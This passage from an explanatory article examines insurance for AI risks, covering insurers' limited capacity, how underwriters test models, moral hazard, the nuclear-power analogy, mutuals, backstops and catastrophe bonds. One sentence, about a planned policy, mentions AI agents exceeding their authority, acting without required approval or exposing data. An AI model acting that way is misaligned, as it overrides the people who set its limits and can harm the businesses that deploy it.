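The last amount isn't available for AI, because the same capital backs the insurance on American homes, cars and businesses. The $20 billion isn't available yet either, since it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, whose accidents insurers have studied for decades. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10% of the limit. He expects no insurer to sell coverage much above $500 million.

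Developers already have claims larger than that. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, that the largest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and cannot find it. He has a commercial interest in selling more cover, but Anthropic's own account supports his claim.

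### What AI insurers test before they sell

Some insurers sell policies written for AI. HSB, a subsidiary of Munich Re, launched one for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. Cowbell plans another from January 2027, to cover businesses when their AI agents exceed their authority, act without required approval or expose data, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

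Underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, often estimate risk by running a model many times on simulated tasks like the client's and counting its mistakes. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 serious errors in 10,000 simulated conversations. A client with a million conversations a year can expect about 2,000 errors, and if one in 200 leads to a $5,000 claim, the insurer should expect to pay $50,000 a year. Like customers' own trials, simulations can miss rare failures, any one of which might be very expensive.

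The specialist insurer Armilla AI says in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that it measures a model's performance and the client's controls and governance. In Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, staff of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI, argue that insurers profit by setting standards, funding safety research and auditing clients. Both companies are describing what they sell. Their argument is plausible because an insurer that tests badly loses its own money, but this incentive did not protect the insurers that guaranteed complex mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. According to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, they misjudged the securities and made them more attractive to investors, and some then needed rescuing.

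Insurers also can't simply reuse the checks they developed for cyber policies. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from April 2025 to March 2026 and found that in 329 of them no standard cybersecurity control would have helped. For instance, multi-factor authentication confirms who is using a system but doesn't stop a court filing from citing an invented case.

Many AI policies limit cover to what the insurer has examined. According to Bloomberg Law, some apply only to a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the client can't explain. Since developers can't fully explain how large models reach their answers, that exclusion could remove much of the cover a client thought it had bought. The insurer QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act only for clients that can show they follow the Act's governance rules.

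### When insurance makes firms more careful

Trout's paper proposes a way to predict whether insurance will reduce harm overall. It weighs moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance can encourage, against insurers' efforts to prevent claims, such as inspections, safety research and conditions of cover. Insurance can reduce harm overall only if firms would otherwise take too little care and insurers have the means and the motive to correct them. Trout now works for AIUC, which would gain from more demand for AI insurance, but he writes that he did the research before joining and that AIUC did not pay for it.

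Insurance is better suited to preventing rare disasters that hurt outsiders than frequent small accidents that hurt customers. Customers and courts already press firms to prevent the small accidents, and an insurer with thousands of small policies has little reason to inspect each client. Firms neglect the rare disasters, and an insurer that covers them has to learn about the risk before losses occur. In studies of pollution insurance, coverage for routine pollution had little benefit and sometimes seemed to make firms more careless, while coverage for large spills and leaks from storage tanks seemed to reduce accidents.

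Nuclear power is Trout's main example of success. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums to what the inspectors find. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) adds that insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while the latest government report put it at 1 in 20,000. The insurers had very little data, but their estimate turned out to be roughly right.

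Insurers can also reduce their own costs without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, so that nobody could use the findings to prove negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers might refuse to protect executives from personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem internally. Executives would then have a strong reason to fix reported problems, but the policy could have a similar effect because they would also have a reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

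Trout thinks insuring frontier AI could resemble insuring nuclear power. A few large developers would hold the policies, so an insurer could study each one closely. Developers also have reasons to take too little care, and an insurer doesn't share them. They are racing for market share, their rivals benefit from any safety research they publish, and their founders tend to be optimists. Some smaller developers could not pay for a large accident, while Trout expects companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet to survive a $20 billion bill.

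The analogy with reactors is imperfect because AI changes much faster and most of the people who understand its risks work for developers. Where victims must prove negligence, courts tend to compare a firm with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering every developer could save money by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability.

Premiums alone would also be a weak incentive. In the earlier misuse example, a $50 million safeguard reduced the probability of a $500 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points. An insurer that covered the developer for $2 billion would save $2 million in expected claims and might reduce the premium by $4 million, so the developer still wouldn't buy the safeguard. The insurer could make the safeguard a condition of cover, but if the developer had a choice of insurers, it would go to one that didn't, and if it had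 no duty to insure, it could go without cover.

### Who would set the price without past losses?

Several proposals would create the missing cover, but someone would have to price it without a record of AI catastrophes. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes a dispute over whether that is possible. Sceptics point out that cyber insurance is still immature after two decades.

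*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, together with strict liability for some harms. Trout warns that a broad requirement with low limits would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and wait to learn from small claims what to charge. He would require only the leading developers to insure, for at least $2 billion each, against named catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons. He would bar them from using their own insurance subsidiaries, which would not be independent.

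Ordinary insurers wouldn't sell such policies, so Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Engineers on loan from the developers could help to set the premiums. They know the most about the risk, but their employers would benefit from low premiums. Rivals would provide some check, since they would lose money if the mutual undercharged one of its members. If developers failed to agree, the government could force insurers to form a joint pool, but those insurers would know less about AI and probably charge more. Even if the annual premium were 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or slightly more than a day of Anthropic's recent revenue. If the insurer could judge only a developer's size, the premium wouldn't reward safeguards, though it would make rapid expansion more expensive.

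A government backstop would pay for losses above some level, and some industry officials have asked for one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped selling terrorism cover or limited it. Construction projects stalled because lenders required the cover, and the US government began offering insurance at subsidised rates. The government sets the price of a backstop, and the industry will press for a low one. A free or cheap backstop would weaken caution, just as banks' creditors were less careful when they expected rescues. Charging each developer according to its risk would avoid this, but the government would then need expert estimates like those in Trout's 2024 scheme.

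In September 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), which proposes four measures. Allen recommends a database of AI incidents at NIST, the federal standards agency, and a working group of state insurance regulators. He also recommends government licensing of independent verifiers of AI systems and a staged backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear accidents. Private insurers would still set most prices, with better information. The database would help insurers price common failures within a few years, but it would contain no catastrophes, so officials would have to price the backstop largely by judgment. Allen's main aim is to help businesses adopt AI, and making cover easier to buy could increase the use of risky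 systems unless the verifiers are strict.

Catastrophe bonds would let investors set the price of the risk. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive high interest, but if a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue such bonds and pay a surcharge based on an independent index of their safety practices.

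The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and, because the risk is so uncertain, demand four to six times that amount on top. Developers would then pay 10 to 14% a year. If five of them each paid $10 million, the fund would hold about $350 million to $500 million, at most 0.05% of a $1 trillion harm. The 2% is a guess, and the price of any such bond would also be a guess at first. Developers with poor scores from auditors would pay a surcharge, but nobody could yet check those scores against actual disasters. A surcharge of 4 percentage points on $100 million of cover would add $4 million a year, about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

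The bond's terms must also define what counts as a disaster. The bond could pay out after a court award, which would identify the responsible developer but could take years. Paying out when losses across the industry pass a threshold is simpler, but careful developers would share the cost of a careless one's accident. AI shares would probably fall after such a disaster too, so investors who owned both the shares and the bonds would lose twice. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers and regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they could not judge the risk.
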